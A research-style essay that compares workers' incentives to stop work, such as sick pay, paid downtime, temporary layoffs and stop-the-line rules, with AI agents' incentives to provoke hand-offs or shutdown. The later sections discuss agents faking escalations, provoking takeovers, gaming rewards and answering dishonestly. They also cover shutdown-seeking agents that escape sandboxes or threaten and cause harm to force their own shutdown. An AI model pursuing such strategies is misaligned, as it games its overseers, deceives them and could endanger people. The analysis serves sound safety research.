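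Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it's harder to apply?* gives the first explanation, that the people who stopped applying were more likely than others to have been accepted. Both explanations mean that the closures kept benefits from people who met the official standard. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education. If the burden had worked as a test of need, one would expect the effect to be largest for the healthiest applicants.

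The Austrian rule and the American closures both reduced applications, but among different people. The stricter Austrian standard discouraged those who expected to fail it, while the closures discouraged those who could not manage the added burden of applying, whether or not they would have passed.

Crowding at the neighbouring offices caused much of the burden and seems to have mattered more than longer journeys or a lack of information. More staff at those offices might therefore have brought back many of the missing applicants without any change in the medical standard.

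## Paid downtime: who causes the stoppage and who is charged for it

Some paid stoppages are easier to cause on purpose than a disability. A disability claimant may exaggerate a bad back but will rarely injure it deliberately. A machine operator who is paid while the machine is down can jam it, and a firm whose idle workers live on public benefits decides how many of them are idle. These cases are closer to manufactured escalation than sick leave is. They are also harder to check, because a mechanic who confirms that a machine is jammed may not learn how it happened.

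### When a broken machine pays better

Under a piece rate, a worker earns a set amount for each part, and a broken machine makes none. A firm may therefore pay an hourly rate for downtime, so that workers don't lose money through faults they didn't cause.

Suppose the piece rate is 1 per part and downtime pays 18 an hour. On an easy job the operator makes 25 parts an hour, so downtime has a replacement rate of 0.72. On an awkward job with a badly set rate, the same operator makes only 15 parts an hour, so the replacement rate rises to 1.2 and the operator earns more when the machine is broken than when it is running.

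As with sick pay, an operator may prefer downtime even when it pays less than working, because they can rest. If an hour's rest is worth 5, the easy job is worth 20 an hour and the awkward one 10.

The firm might try to be fair by paying downtime at the operator's average earnings. If the operator spends half the time on each of the first two jobs, the average is 20. Downtime is then better than the awkward job by 10 an hour and as good as the easy one. Cutting downtime pay to 10 would remove the gain from stopping the awkward job, but an operator whose machine broke down by accident during the easy job would lose 15 an hour.

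### What observers saw on the shop floor

The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945 and kept a daily record. The shop paid piece rates but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. Roy's *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) reports that when a job's rate was so poor that operators could hardly beat the guarantee, they slowed down and took the 85 cents. An operator who could have made 95 cents an hour by working as hard as possible would have gained only 10 cents an hour for the effort.

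These operators had no need to break anything, because they were guaranteed minimum pay even when they produced little, and nobody had to approve a stoppage first. A firm that pays for downtime but guarantees no minimum pay gives its operators more reason to damage a machine.

On well-paid jobs, Roy's colleagues held back output to keep their earnings to about $1.25 an hour, because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining*, a US government bulletin from 1942, also attributes much of workers' hostility toward incentive pay to past rate cuts. Economists call holding back output for this reason the *ratchet effect*. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) reports many anecdotes about it but says it is hard to identify in real workplaces, because a researcher would have to know how much the workers could have produced.

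Laurie Taylor and Paul Walton collected cases of deliberate stoppage in *Industrial Sabotage* (1971). Shop assistants described pressing several keys on the till at once to jam it and get a few minutes' rest. Railway workers described blocking a line with trucks, which held up the shunting for hours. Both are manufactured stoppages, because the workers created the fault that excused them from working.

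Roy's study and Taylor and Walton's are observational, and neither estimates how often workers stop a machine to get a rest. Roy watched only one shop. Linstead (1985), in *Breaking the “Purity Rule”*, notes that Taylor and Walton relied on verbal accounts, press reports or hearsay, and that little had been written about industrial sabotage. People who sabotage machines have good reason to keep quiet about it, and those who do talk may choose their best stories.

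In a field experiment at a call centre, researchers varied how closely the employer monitored its staff. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, a significant fraction of employees cheated more when they were less likely to be caught, but a substantial share did not. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them. This suggests that a payoff for breaking the till would tempt some shop assistants but not others, though the experiment wasn't about stoppages.

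### Layoffs that public insurance pays for

Employers can also start a paid stoppage, and the evidence for this is much better. In a *temporary layoff*, a firm with too few orders sends workers home without wages and expects to call them back. In the United States, these workers can claim unemployment benefits without having to look for another job.

Feldstein's *The Importance of Temporary Layoffs* (1975) showed that, from 1960 onwards, American manufacturers rehired about 85 workers for every 100 they laid off. Most laid-off workers seemed to be waiting to be called back. In March 1974, only 10% of people on layoff said they had looked for work in the previous week, compared with 63% of those who had lost their jobs outright.

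Feldstein argued that unemployment insurance subsidised these layoffs. Suppose that in a slack month a worker's output is worth 1,500, the benefit is 2,000, and the worker values a month off at 300. If the worker stays on, the firm and the worker have 1,500 to share. If the firm lays the worker off and pays nothing towards the benefit, they have 2,300. The layoff therefore gains them 800 and costs the insurance fund 2,000. Without the benefit, the layoff would be worth only 300 to them, so the worker would stay on.

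Workers may not object to being laid off. Feldstein points out that although an individual layoff is involuntary, employees help choose the rules for layoffs, for instance through their union. The firm and its workers can both gain from these rules, while the other employers who pay into the unemployment insurance fund have no say in them.

To discourage this, American states use *experience rating*, which raises an employer's payroll tax when its former workers claim benefits. It does much the same job as the intervention cost that Li and colleagues charged their driving agent. Let *y* be the worker's output, *l* the value of the time off, *b* the benefit and *c* the share of it that the employer eventually pays back. A layoff benefits the firm and worker together when:

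*y* < *l* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

In the example, if employers pay nothing back, the threshold is 2,300. *Temporary Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (Komatsu, 2024) puts the average American employer's repayment at 29%. At that rate the threshold falls to 1,720, and the layoff still goes ahead because the worker's output is worth only 1,500. If employers paid back everything, the threshold would be 300, and the firm would stop work only when the output was worth less than the time off.

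### Why employers pay back so little

States set minimum and maximum tax rates for unemployment insurance. An employer already at the maximum pays nothing extra for another layoff, and one well within the range that gets the minimum rate may also pay nothing extra. Marks (1984), in *Incomplete experience rating in State unemployment insurance*, followed more than 17,000 New Jersey employers from 1975 to 1978. Only about half of the rated employers had a tax rate that could move both up and down. Marks estimated that about two thirds of those at the maximum were there more or less permanently. But the employers at the two limits tended to be small and accounted for only about 20% of employment.

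Anderson and Meyer (1993), in *The Unemployment Insurance Payroll Tax and Interindustry and Interfirm Subsidies*, calculate the share of a firm's workforce whose unemployment benefits the maximum tax rate can fund. They multiply that rate by the taxable wage and divide by a year's benefits. In 1992 the share averaged 6.75% across the states. A builder taxed at the maximum rate with 10% of its workforce on benefits throughout the year would pay about two thirds of the cost of those benefits, and other employers would pay the rest.

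Construction firms in the 22 states that Anderson and Meyer studied drew about two thirds more in benefits than they paid in tax. Firms in finance, insurance and real estate drew roughly half of what they paid. This pattern had lasted for 30 years. That weakens the argument that employers need insurance against unexpected layoffs, since a builder who lays people off every winter can predict those layoffs.

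### How many layoffs the subsidy causes

In an influential 1983 estimate, the economist Robert Topel found, as Marks reports, that the subsidy accounted for more than a quarter of all layoffs in the data and affected temporary layoffs more than the level of benefits did. *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Benefits on Layoffs*, which used records of individual firms and workers, attributes just over 20% of temporary layoffs to incomplete experience rating. The Cato Institute gives a range of 5% to 30% across studies.

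Much of the evidence comes from comparing states or employers that face different tax rules. *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and the Cyclical and Seasonal Properties of Unemployment* (1994) found fewer temporary layoffs where experience rating was tighter, especially in recessions. This fits Feldstein's argument, since more workers have output below the threshold in a recession. But states with stable industries may also choose different tax rules. The study of firm and worker records found the same correlation, with a warning against treating it as proof of cause and effect.

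Komatsu studied changes in benefit levels between 2001 and 2018. When a state's average benefit rose by 10%, an employed worker's monthly chance of temporary layoff rose by about 4%. Permanent layoffs did not change significantly, so the extra temporary layoffs seem to have replaced work rather than permanent layoffs. The elasticity of about 0.4 happens to match the German sick-leave figure for 1999, although here employers decided when work stopped.

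Komatsu also examined North Carolina, which cut its maximum weekly benefit from about $550 to $350 in 2013. The average payment fell by 20%. Temporary layoffs then fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a month, compared with the fall of only about 0.04 points that the national estimate would predict. Permanent layoffs fell by a similar amount, which the national estimate would not predict. Something else may have been improving in North Carolina at the time, so the national estimate is more reliable.

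In Komatsu's model, charging employers the full amount reduces temporary layoffs by 36% but does not end them. Benefits also make workers less eager to look for other jobs, so a firm can send them home with less risk of losing them. Experience rating leaves that part of the incentive in place.

### What employers do when they have to pay

Washington State offers the clearest test of charging employers for layoffs. From 1972 to 1984 every employer there paid the same unemployment insurance tax rate, however many people it laid off. In 1985 the state introduced experience rating, largely because a new federal law would otherwise have forced it to overtax most firms. Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer compared what followed with what happened in Oregon and Idaho. NBER's *An Experience-Rated UI System Reduces Claims* (1999) reports that claims fell and that both claims and unemployment became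 less seasonal. Some employers evidently found it cheaper to keep people on through the slack months.

Employers also had a new reason to contest their former workers' claims. Denials to workers who had separated from their firms rose by between 51% and 66%, depending on the year. NBER describes this as policing the system against invalid claims, which may be right, but the number of denials doesn't show how many were deserved, and an employer saves the same tax by defeating a valid claim. In *Creating a More Dynamic Unemployment Insurance System*, Darling (2024) proposes abolishing experience rating, partly because it also discourages hiring. A firm that will have to pay if it lets a new employee go may avoid the risk of hiring a young applicant.

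Many European governments instead subsidise *short-time work*, in which firms cut hours, the state replaces part of the lost pay, and workers keep their jobs. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux studied the French scheme during the 2008–09 recession in *When Short-Time Work Works* (2018). The scheme saved jobs at a low cost per job, but only in firms whose revenue had fallen sharply. In their model, a firm with a milder fall would have kept its workers anyway, so the subsidy just leads it to cut their hours. A government could target the scheme better by checking revenue, because a fall in revenue is harder for a firm to manufacture than a shortage of work.

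### Permission to stop the line

Employers who let workers stop production usually worry that they will do it too little. Toyota's assembly lines have a rope or button at each station. According to the company's own account, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who notices something wrong pulls the rope, which lights a numbered lamp, and a supervisor rushes over to help. The line stops only when it reaches the end of the current job, and another Lean Blog post (2026) explains that it doesn't stop at all if they fix the problem before then.

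The BBC once reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it about twice a week. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) attributes Ford's figure to fear and mistrust. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't show how many faults Ford's workers let through. The Toyota figure is also uncertain, since Gemba Academy puts it at 5,000 pulls a day. Both Toyota figures count requests for help, most of which never stopped the line.

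Workers gain little from a false alarm under Toyota's design. Pulling the cord brings a supervisor to the station within about a minute, while the supposed fault can still be inspected, and the line usually keeps moving, so the worker doesn't get a rest. This probably helps explain why a plant can tolerate thousands of pulls without a strict test for each one.

Safety specialists have a similar worry about dangerous jobs. *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a column in JPT, which is published by a society of petroleum engineers, says that many front-line employees are too reluctant to stop a job, however often managers tell them they may. *Stop-work authority*, in Safety+Health, cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. For these workers, the stopping value may be well below the continuation value, even when continuing could injure someone.

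Reluctance isn't universal, though. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, report on three months of fieldwork at a water company, including shifts with six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. For example, a plumber working alone might leave a deep pipe to a pair with an excavator. Crew members found these decisions easy and didn't think of them as safety decisions, because they were choosing the best way to get the job done.

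Written procedures had much less effect. They sometimes made a crew consider stopping but seldom led it to stop. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably face the same problem, so the first crew didn't think passing the job on would make it any safer.

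## How far evidence about workers applies to trained agents

Several writers compare AI agents with employees. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that delegating work to an AI raises a problem like moral hazard, and mentions agents that hide their abilities and act "lazy". *Reliable agent engineering should integrate* (2025) compares a firm with a system of language-model agents, and likens the employment contract to the reward function. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a long-lived personal agent as one side of an employment relation and uses "compensation" to mean pay.

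This table matches sick pay, disability benefits and paid downtime to an agent's reasons for provoking a shutdown or hand-off. No published work seems to draw any of these analogies, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| For workers | For an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit level | Stopping value | A worker on leave also gets to rest |
| Doctor's certificate | Evidence required for a hand-off | A doctor writes the certificate, but an agent may write its own logs |
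| Unpaid waiting day | Trigger cost, a fixed charge per request | A worker feels the loss at once, but an agent may only learn from it in training |
| Home visit | Audit after the operator accepts a hand-off | A worker remembers the visit, but an agent may not |
| Experience rating | Intervention cost | States cap the tax, but designers need not cap the penalty |

A waiting day costs every claimant a day's pay, while experience rating usually charges employers more when their former workers draw more in benefits. The flat cost of 1 per takeover in the driving study by Li and colleagues was more like a waiting day. HACO's usual cost was closer to experience rating, because it rose with the disagreement between the agent and the human.

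### The direction of the response

Workers take more leave when it pays better. A trained agent should respond in the same direction, provided that the reward shapes its behaviour.

Language models trained to say "I don't know" provide some evidence. Abstaining resembles a hand-off because it ends the attempt and earns a fixed score, whereas the score for an answer depends on whether it is right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adjusts the same reward to control how often a model gives up partway through its reasoning.

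Designers use penalties to discourage agents from requesting help. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) looks for the penalty per request that keeps an agent within a set number of requests, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies a fixed penalty each time an agent consults a stronger model.

Relaxing the conditions for a hand-off should also increase the number of hand-offs, because more requests will succeed. It may reduce faking at the same time, as it did when the on-call engineer accepted every request from the coding agent.

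*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that incentive schemes for people, such as performance pay, do not readily apply to AI agents, which have no self-interest to appeal to. This is a good objection to offering a bonus to an agent whose training is over. The objection is weaker during training, because the driving agent learned to head for the edge of the road without any notion of its own interests.

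The same work argues that AI agents lack competence more often than motivation. An agent that doesn't notice a missing merging rule won't ask about it, whatever the reward. But rewards can also build competence. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* reports that training an agent with a reward for well-chosen questions improved both its questions and its success on the tasks.

### Why the size of the response differs

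The elasticities from German sick pay can't tell an operator how many more hand-offs to expect from an agent.

One reason is that workers value rest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine employee who gets a fixed wage and finds hard work unpleasant, modeled as a loss of 10. The employee shirks because hard work earns nothing extra. If the loss were 0, the employee would have no reason to shirk.

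Many workers stay at home at a replacement rate of 0.8, but that rate gives an agent no reason to stop, because an agent normally has no equivalent of tiredness. Training can create one, for example by deducting a point per timestep, but designers can see that penalty in the reward.

Workers may also find a check embarrassing or tiresome, which helps explain why an earlier certificate deadline shortened absences in Sweden even though officials rejected almost nobody. A check that an agent always passes would not deter it unless going through the check reduced its reward. Uncertainty about the penalty may also have made the Italian home visits a stronger deterrent. But many training methods respond to average reward, so an uncertain penalty should deter an agent about as much as a fixed one with the same average.

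Workers also differ from one another, which makes their combined response to incentives more gradual. Suppose that 1,000 workers with colds can each earn 100 by going to work, and that the amounts they would give up to stay at home are spread evenly from 0 to 100. For comparison, suppose that 1,000 copies of one agent each have a job with a continuation value of 65.

| Sick pay or stopping value | Workers who stay at home | Copies that stop |
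|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 0 |
| 60 | 600 | 0 |
| 70 | 700 | 1,000 |

An operator who tried only 40 and 60 would conclude that the stopping value made no difference.

In practice, jobs vary even when the copies are identical. With a stopping value of 60, the copies would hand off the jobs worth less than 60 and keep the rest, so the total would rise smoothly as the stopping value increased. But this assumes that an agent can learn to quit one kind of job without changing what it does on the others, even though a neural network uses many of the same parameters for both.

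Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer lost points, and abstaining scored 0. They chose the mix so that answering every question would lose points on average.

They then tested the model on 500 easy questions that it had not trained on. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. All three runs had the same result. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. Losses on the hard questions had therefore taught it to abstain on the easy ones too.

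Che and colleagues also prove that a model with a separate adjustable setting for each question would not collapse in this way. Training usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model, which should counteract the collapse, but in their analysis the penalty's corrective effect fades as the probability of answering approaches zero. The average reward rises toward zero at the same time, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

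A model that stops answering doesn't always stop permanently. In a single run, a larger model stopped within ten steps and started answering again after more than 6,000. The experiments used only one family of models and a mixture chosen to make the collapse possible, so they don't show how common it is.

Workers sometimes act together as well. On New Year's Eve 2014, 764 of 900 local police officers in Rome reported sick, according to Boeri and colleagues. People need a shared occasion or some coordination to act together, whereas copies of one policy do so whenever they face the same situation.

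An agent's response also depends on its earlier training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a model logic puzzles in which it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. When it didn't follow, the model could falsely claim that it did and collect a guaranteed reward. An honest answer earned 39% more, but only if a checker accepted the model's supporting work.

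In three runs that used these rewards from the start, the share of honest answers fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. Three other runs used the same rewards but started from a version of the model already trained on a reward for valid work alone. In those runs, the share never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%.

The earlier training had raised the checker's acceptance rate for supporting work from 66% to 77%. An honest answer was therefore worth 0.92 times the guaranteed reward to the model without this training and 1.07 times to the model with it. An operator who knew only the current rewards would have missed this difference. Workers with different skills also respond differently to the same benefit, but an employer can't copy one worker's history into a thousand others, as an operator can with a model.

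### Predictions that could fail

If the comparison is sound, an agent's use of hand-offs should stay low until the stopping value approaches the continuation value, then rise sharply. A steady rise at much lower stopping values, as seen among workers, would count against the comparison.

Bottman and Oblomkov ran a fairly direct test with school maths problems. The model scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost points for a wrong answer. Before training, it was right on 70% of the problems it answered. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer, which changes how good the model must be for answering to beat abstaining:

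| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile | Share of problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The results fit the prediction, although the last two penalties are far apart. At a penalty of 2.93, the model started below the required accuracy but passed it within 40 steps, so answering became worthwhile. The threshold therefore depends on what the agent can do by the end of training as well as at the start. In the driving study, the agent trained without a penalty for interventions learned to provoke takeovers, which is consistent with the predicted direction, but the study compared too few settings to locate a threshold.

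Quitting should also concentrate on hard tasks, where the continuation value is lowest. In the maths experiment with a penalty of 2.93, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others.

The pattern disappeared at a penalty of 9.36, when the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts. The collapse on easy trivia questions is another exception. So this prediction seems to hold near the threshold but not far beyond it. An agent that hands off easy jobs may still be responding to its losses on hard ones. The driving study doesn't help here because it averages the modified agents' results over all the test roads.

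A flat penalty for interventions should stop an agent from reporting real problems. The driving study comes close to showing this, because the agent with a flat penalty stayed parked. But the human decided when to take over in that study, so it didn't test whether an agent would report a real problem.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) calculate how a fee for asking delays an agent's question. In their model, the agent needs information that it can look for in old records or request from a human. In one example, it asks immediately if the fee is at most 1.5, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

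The records initially have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. After six failed searches, the chance that the records contain the answer is about 2%. The fee of 60 makes the agent keep searching long after it should suspect that only the human can help. It still asks in the end, because in the model it can't finish the task without the answer. A real agent could guess instead, so a high fee might stop it from asking at all.

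*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* evidently addresses a similar danger, since it adds a condition to its training reward to prevent agents from never asking. A direct test would be to give agents tasks with known faults, train them with different flat penalties, and count the faults they fail to report.

Audits should change an agent's behaviour only if their results are used in training. Home visits in Italy had a lasting effect, presumably because workers remembered them. An agent with a fixed policy and no memory of the audit will send the same false report the next day. A language model might respond, however, if its instructions or its own notes mention the audit.

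The closest evidence again comes from the logic puzzles. In some runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers only when the checker accepted the supporting work. In others, they gave the same reward at random, with the same initial average, although the checker still graded every attempt. They compared two pairs of runs in which the model kept giving honest answers to the end. The share of valid work rose from 77% to 86% and 87% in the runs where the grades affected the reward, and stayed at 77% where they didn't.

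These grades measured the quality of the work, not whether requests were faked, so the prediction about audits of hand-offs is still untested. The driving study doesn't test it either, because its penalties fed directly into training. An experiment could audit two copies of an agent that manufactures escalations, retrain only one on the results, and see whether the other changes.

Even without retraining the agent, an operator could use the results to choose which hand-offs to inspect. The Italian social security administration does something similar for private-sector sick leave, using an algorithm to rank certificates by how likely a visit is to find an irregularity. Inspecting selectively could catch more false reports, but the agent would go on sending them.

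## Agents designed to seek shutdown

The driving methods treat a gain from being stopped as a fault to penalise. Goldstein and Robinson propose building that gain in on purpose. The only final goal of their *shutdown-seeking agent* is to be shut down, and its developers control what it must do to get there. The developers place it in an "unfriendly environment", where it cannot shut down until it has done useful work or acquired a dangerous capability.

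### The button in the safe

One of their examples is meant for developers who worry that an agent might learn to hack:

1. The developers give the agent the goal of pressing a shutdown button.
2. They lock the button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code.
3. They offer the agent access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks.
4. An agent that can't crack the code does the tasks, because that is its only way to the button.
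5. An agent that learns to hack no longer needs to work. It opens the safe and switches itself off, although it could have used the same skill against people.

Other versions guard against other abilities. The shutdown instructions could be on a website, so that an agent that gets online would find them and shut down. Or the developers could command the agent not to shut down, so that it could shut down only by learning to disobey.

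In each version, the agent takes whichever route is most likely to end in shutdown. If doing its task gives it a 90% chance of reaching the button and guessing the code gives it one chance in a million, it does the task. If its hacking improves until it can crack the code 95% of the time, it abandons the task and tries to crack the code instead. It would also take any other route with better odds, including one the developers forgot to block.

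Eric Zhang's forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* had suggested much the same thing, naming the idea after a cartoon character who wants to stop existing. LessWrong's *Tripwire* index dates the post to 19 May 2023, twelve days before Goldstein posted a draft of the paper. Conitzer later gave the agent two goals: to shut down if it can and, failing that, to do the task.

### Specifying and rewarding the goal

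Designers often struggle to turn the goal they want into a reward. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that was supposed to pick up a simulated ball but learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it. They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than something like human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use falling below a set level. Training also looks simple, since the designer can put a button in the training environment and give a large reward for each press. The same goal would suit an agent that writes code or one that runs a business.

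They concede that the agent might come to care about pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have a reason to disable the mechanism behind the button, so that it could press the button without shutting down. They suggest making all rewards negative, which, as Martin and colleagues proved, makes ending better than continuing. Conitzer notes that, conversely, an agent that cares only about shutdown may find a destructive way to achieve it, and suggests a goal that requires both pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

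Rewarding progress towards shutdown creates another problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward learned from people's choices can end up crediting steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose that approaching the shutdown button earns 1 point and pressing it earns 10. An agent that can back away and approach again earns more from eleven approaches than from one press, and pressing would stop it from earning any more points, so it has a reason to stay on. The paper supports the shutdown case only by argument, but it points to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to fetch a key.

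A designer can avoid this by rewarding only an actual shutdown. Making the lesson carry over to new situations is harder. One reader of the draft objected that a general-purpose model would learn to press the button only in the training world that contained one, because it could easily tell when it was somewhere else. Goldstein and Robinson accept that training can instil the wrong goal even when the reward is right. They give little reason to think shutdown is easier to instil than most goals, though it seems easier to define.

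### Reasons to take precautions first

Goldstein and Robinson use the term *entrenchment* for an agent going to extremes to make sure it has achieved a harmless goal. An agent that wants at least 1,000 paperclips might make them and then make a million more in case it had miscounted. It can never be certain that it has enough, so it never has a reason to stop. A shutdown-seeking agent avoids this because it can do nothing more once it has succeeded. It also can't mistakenly believe that it has shut down while it is still running.

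Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before shutdown. The agent might fear that a failed attempt to shut down would prevent any further attempts, and so try to overpower people first. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might then block it, so a straightforward attempt is more reliable, and that people who notice the danger can let it shut down. This is convincing for an agent that can already reach the shutdown button, but less so for one that is still locked out and can't press it.

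How long the agent wants to stay off also matters. Goldstein and Robinson think a goal of permanent shutdown is safer, because an agent might defend itself during a temporary one. But an agent that wants to stay off for good has a reason to make sure nobody restarts it. In the comments on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, one reader suggested that such an agent's best plan might be to create a successor that would kill everyone and then shut down. An agent that cared only about ending its current run would have no reason to defend itself while off or to prevent a restart, but designers would have to teach it that narrower goal. If they accidentally taught it to maximise the number of times it shut down, it would want people to keep restarting it.

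The agent must also have a safe idea of what counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson concede that an agent that identified with all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure none was left. An agent that regarded splitting in two as a kind of death might copy itself to bring about its own end. This is a practical difficulty for language models, since the same model can run in thousands of conversations at once and developers keep making modified versions of it. Conitzer adds that an agent might delay its own shutdown to help similar agents shut down, if it took its own helpfulness as evidence that they would do the same for it.

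Goldstein and Robinson also concede that an agent that must make paperclips to earn its shutdown might build specialised *subagents*, new AI systems that help with its work, that don't seek shutdown themselves. They reply that the agent would face the same problem as human developers, because a subagent with the wrong goal could behave unpredictably. The agent would therefore have a reason to build subagents that seek shutdown too. However, this reason applies only to what subagents do before the agent shuts down. A subagent that goes out of control before the paperclips are finished might delay the shutdown, but the agent doesn't care what its subagents do afterwards.

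### Shutdown as an alarm

According to Goldstein and Robinson, monitoring is perhaps the proposal's biggest advantage. If the agent switches itself off before doing its work, the developers learn that it can do something they meant to prevent, and it is already off when they find out. A *tripwire* is a device that detects a sign of danger and triggers a stop. Most tripwires have to catch an agent that may be trying to avoid them, but a shutdown-seeking agent tries to set them off.

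Conitzer sketches a design with one *sandbox*, or closed computing environment, inside another. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the shutdown button, which is between the two. The developers could also set up a public website that triggers shutdown the first time the agent visits it, so that an agent that gained free access to the web would be switched off at once.

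Conitzer then gives an informal proof that such a design could prevent dangerous agents from ever existing. Suppose hacking skill runs from 0 to 10, becomes dangerous at 8 and opens the inner sandbox at 5. Developers build an agent with a skill of 4, which keeps working, and then one with a skill of 6, which shuts itself down. If they stop there, they never build an 8. The proof needs four assumptions:

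- The developers have anticipated every dangerous ability and given each an easier way out of the inner sandbox.
- They improve their agents in small enough steps. A jump from 4 to 9 gives no warning.
- An agent that can get out really does so immediately and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger agents.

Conitzer calls these strong assumptions. The last may be the hardest to rely on, because a company that loses a useful agent will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the next one keeps working. After a few rounds of this, an agent could be dangerous by the time it gets out.

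The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because the agent will stay on if it lacks the dangerous ability or if it never acquired the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their design does little about an agent that has some other goal and behaves well during tests, or one whose goal changes later. Developers could check for the goal by occasionally leaving the safe open. An agent with a different goal could pass that check only by shutting down, which would greatly hinder its goal unless it expected to be restarted.

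The agent may practise the abilities its developers fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that these abilities are useful for almost any goal, so other agents would want them as much, and that this agent would use them only to shut down. The agent might still waste time trying to escape. Conitzer recommends puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves, so that it soon gives up and gets on with the task. This also lowers the risk that people will depend on an agent that escapes years later. If the puzzles are too easy, the agent never does any work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts down as soon as it can as fairly safe but not very useful.

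### Doing harm to get switched off

The safe protects the button, but the developers will surely keep some other way to stop the agent. The agent could therefore skip the work and provoke them into using it, as Soares and colleagues warned. Here the developers have deliberately made the agent value being shut down above everything else, so only the difficulty of provoking them deters it.

Readers of the draft debated this. One argued that for most jobs worth giving to a powerful AI, failing catastrophically is far easier than succeeding, so the agent would choose to fail. The same reader saw no reason for the agent to stop at threats. Real harm is more persuasive than a threat, and large harm is more persuasive than small harm, so the agent would have a reason to cause a great deal of harm.

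Another reader replied that any goal that depends on human behaviour has this problem. An agent that wants staples could threaten to blow up a building unless somebody paid for a staple factory. The objector accepted that other agents might use extortion but pointed out two differences. First, people will try to switch off an agent that makes the staple threat, and it would then lose all its future staples, whereas the shutdown-seeking agent wants to be switched off. Second, people have more reason to give in to the shutdown-seeking agent, because switching it off directly stops the harm it is doing. An agent that has received its staple factory may still break the agreement.

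The first difference matters more, because it takes away the operators' usual defence.

The reader who defended the proposal also suggested that operators commit to shutting the agent down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose the agent's work, but they could learn from each failure and build a better version. This would limit the harm, because an agent that can get itself shut down with a mild threat has no need to carry it out. But the agent would also have little reason to work, like the coding agent when the engineer accepted every hand-off. If the operators instead shut the agent down only in response to serious harm, it would have to do serious harm to force a shutdown.

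### Whether the replies work

Goldstein and Robinson consider two versions of the objection, that manipulation makes the agent unsafe and that it makes the agent useless because people keep switching it off. They treat both problems as signs of a badly designed environment. Suppose an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures until somebody turns it off. The developers can start again with a version that gets a lower reward for disturbing pictures than for drawing cute animals.

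This works for disturbing pictures, because everyone survives the first attempt and learns from it. But an agent that can choose how much harm to do may start with something much worse. The developers also can't lower the reward for misconduct they haven't seen or thought of, so the agent can switch to that instead.

Their more specific suggestion is a *slow shutdown*. When the agent misbehaves, the operators cut its computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. This deters the agent only if it dislikes waiting. Suppose an immediate shutdown is worth 1 to the agent and the value halves with each week of delay. Its job takes one week, after which it can shut down, so working is worth 0.5. A slow shutdown takes two weeks, so it is worth 0.25. The operators intend to use only slow shutdowns, but the more harm the agent does, the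 more likely they are to panic and cut the power at once.

| What the agent does | Chance of an immediate shutdown | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the job | None | 0.5 |
| Does minor harm | 10% | 0.325 |
| Does severe harm | 50% | 0.625 |

The slow shutdown deters minor harm but makes severe harm the agent's best choice. Making the shutdown last for years wouldn't solve this problem, since severe harm would still be worth 0.5 to the agent, as much as the job. To solve it, the operators and anyone else who could cut the power would have to keep the chance of an immediate shutdown low, however severe the harm became. They might manage this if they were sure that an almost-off agent was harmless.

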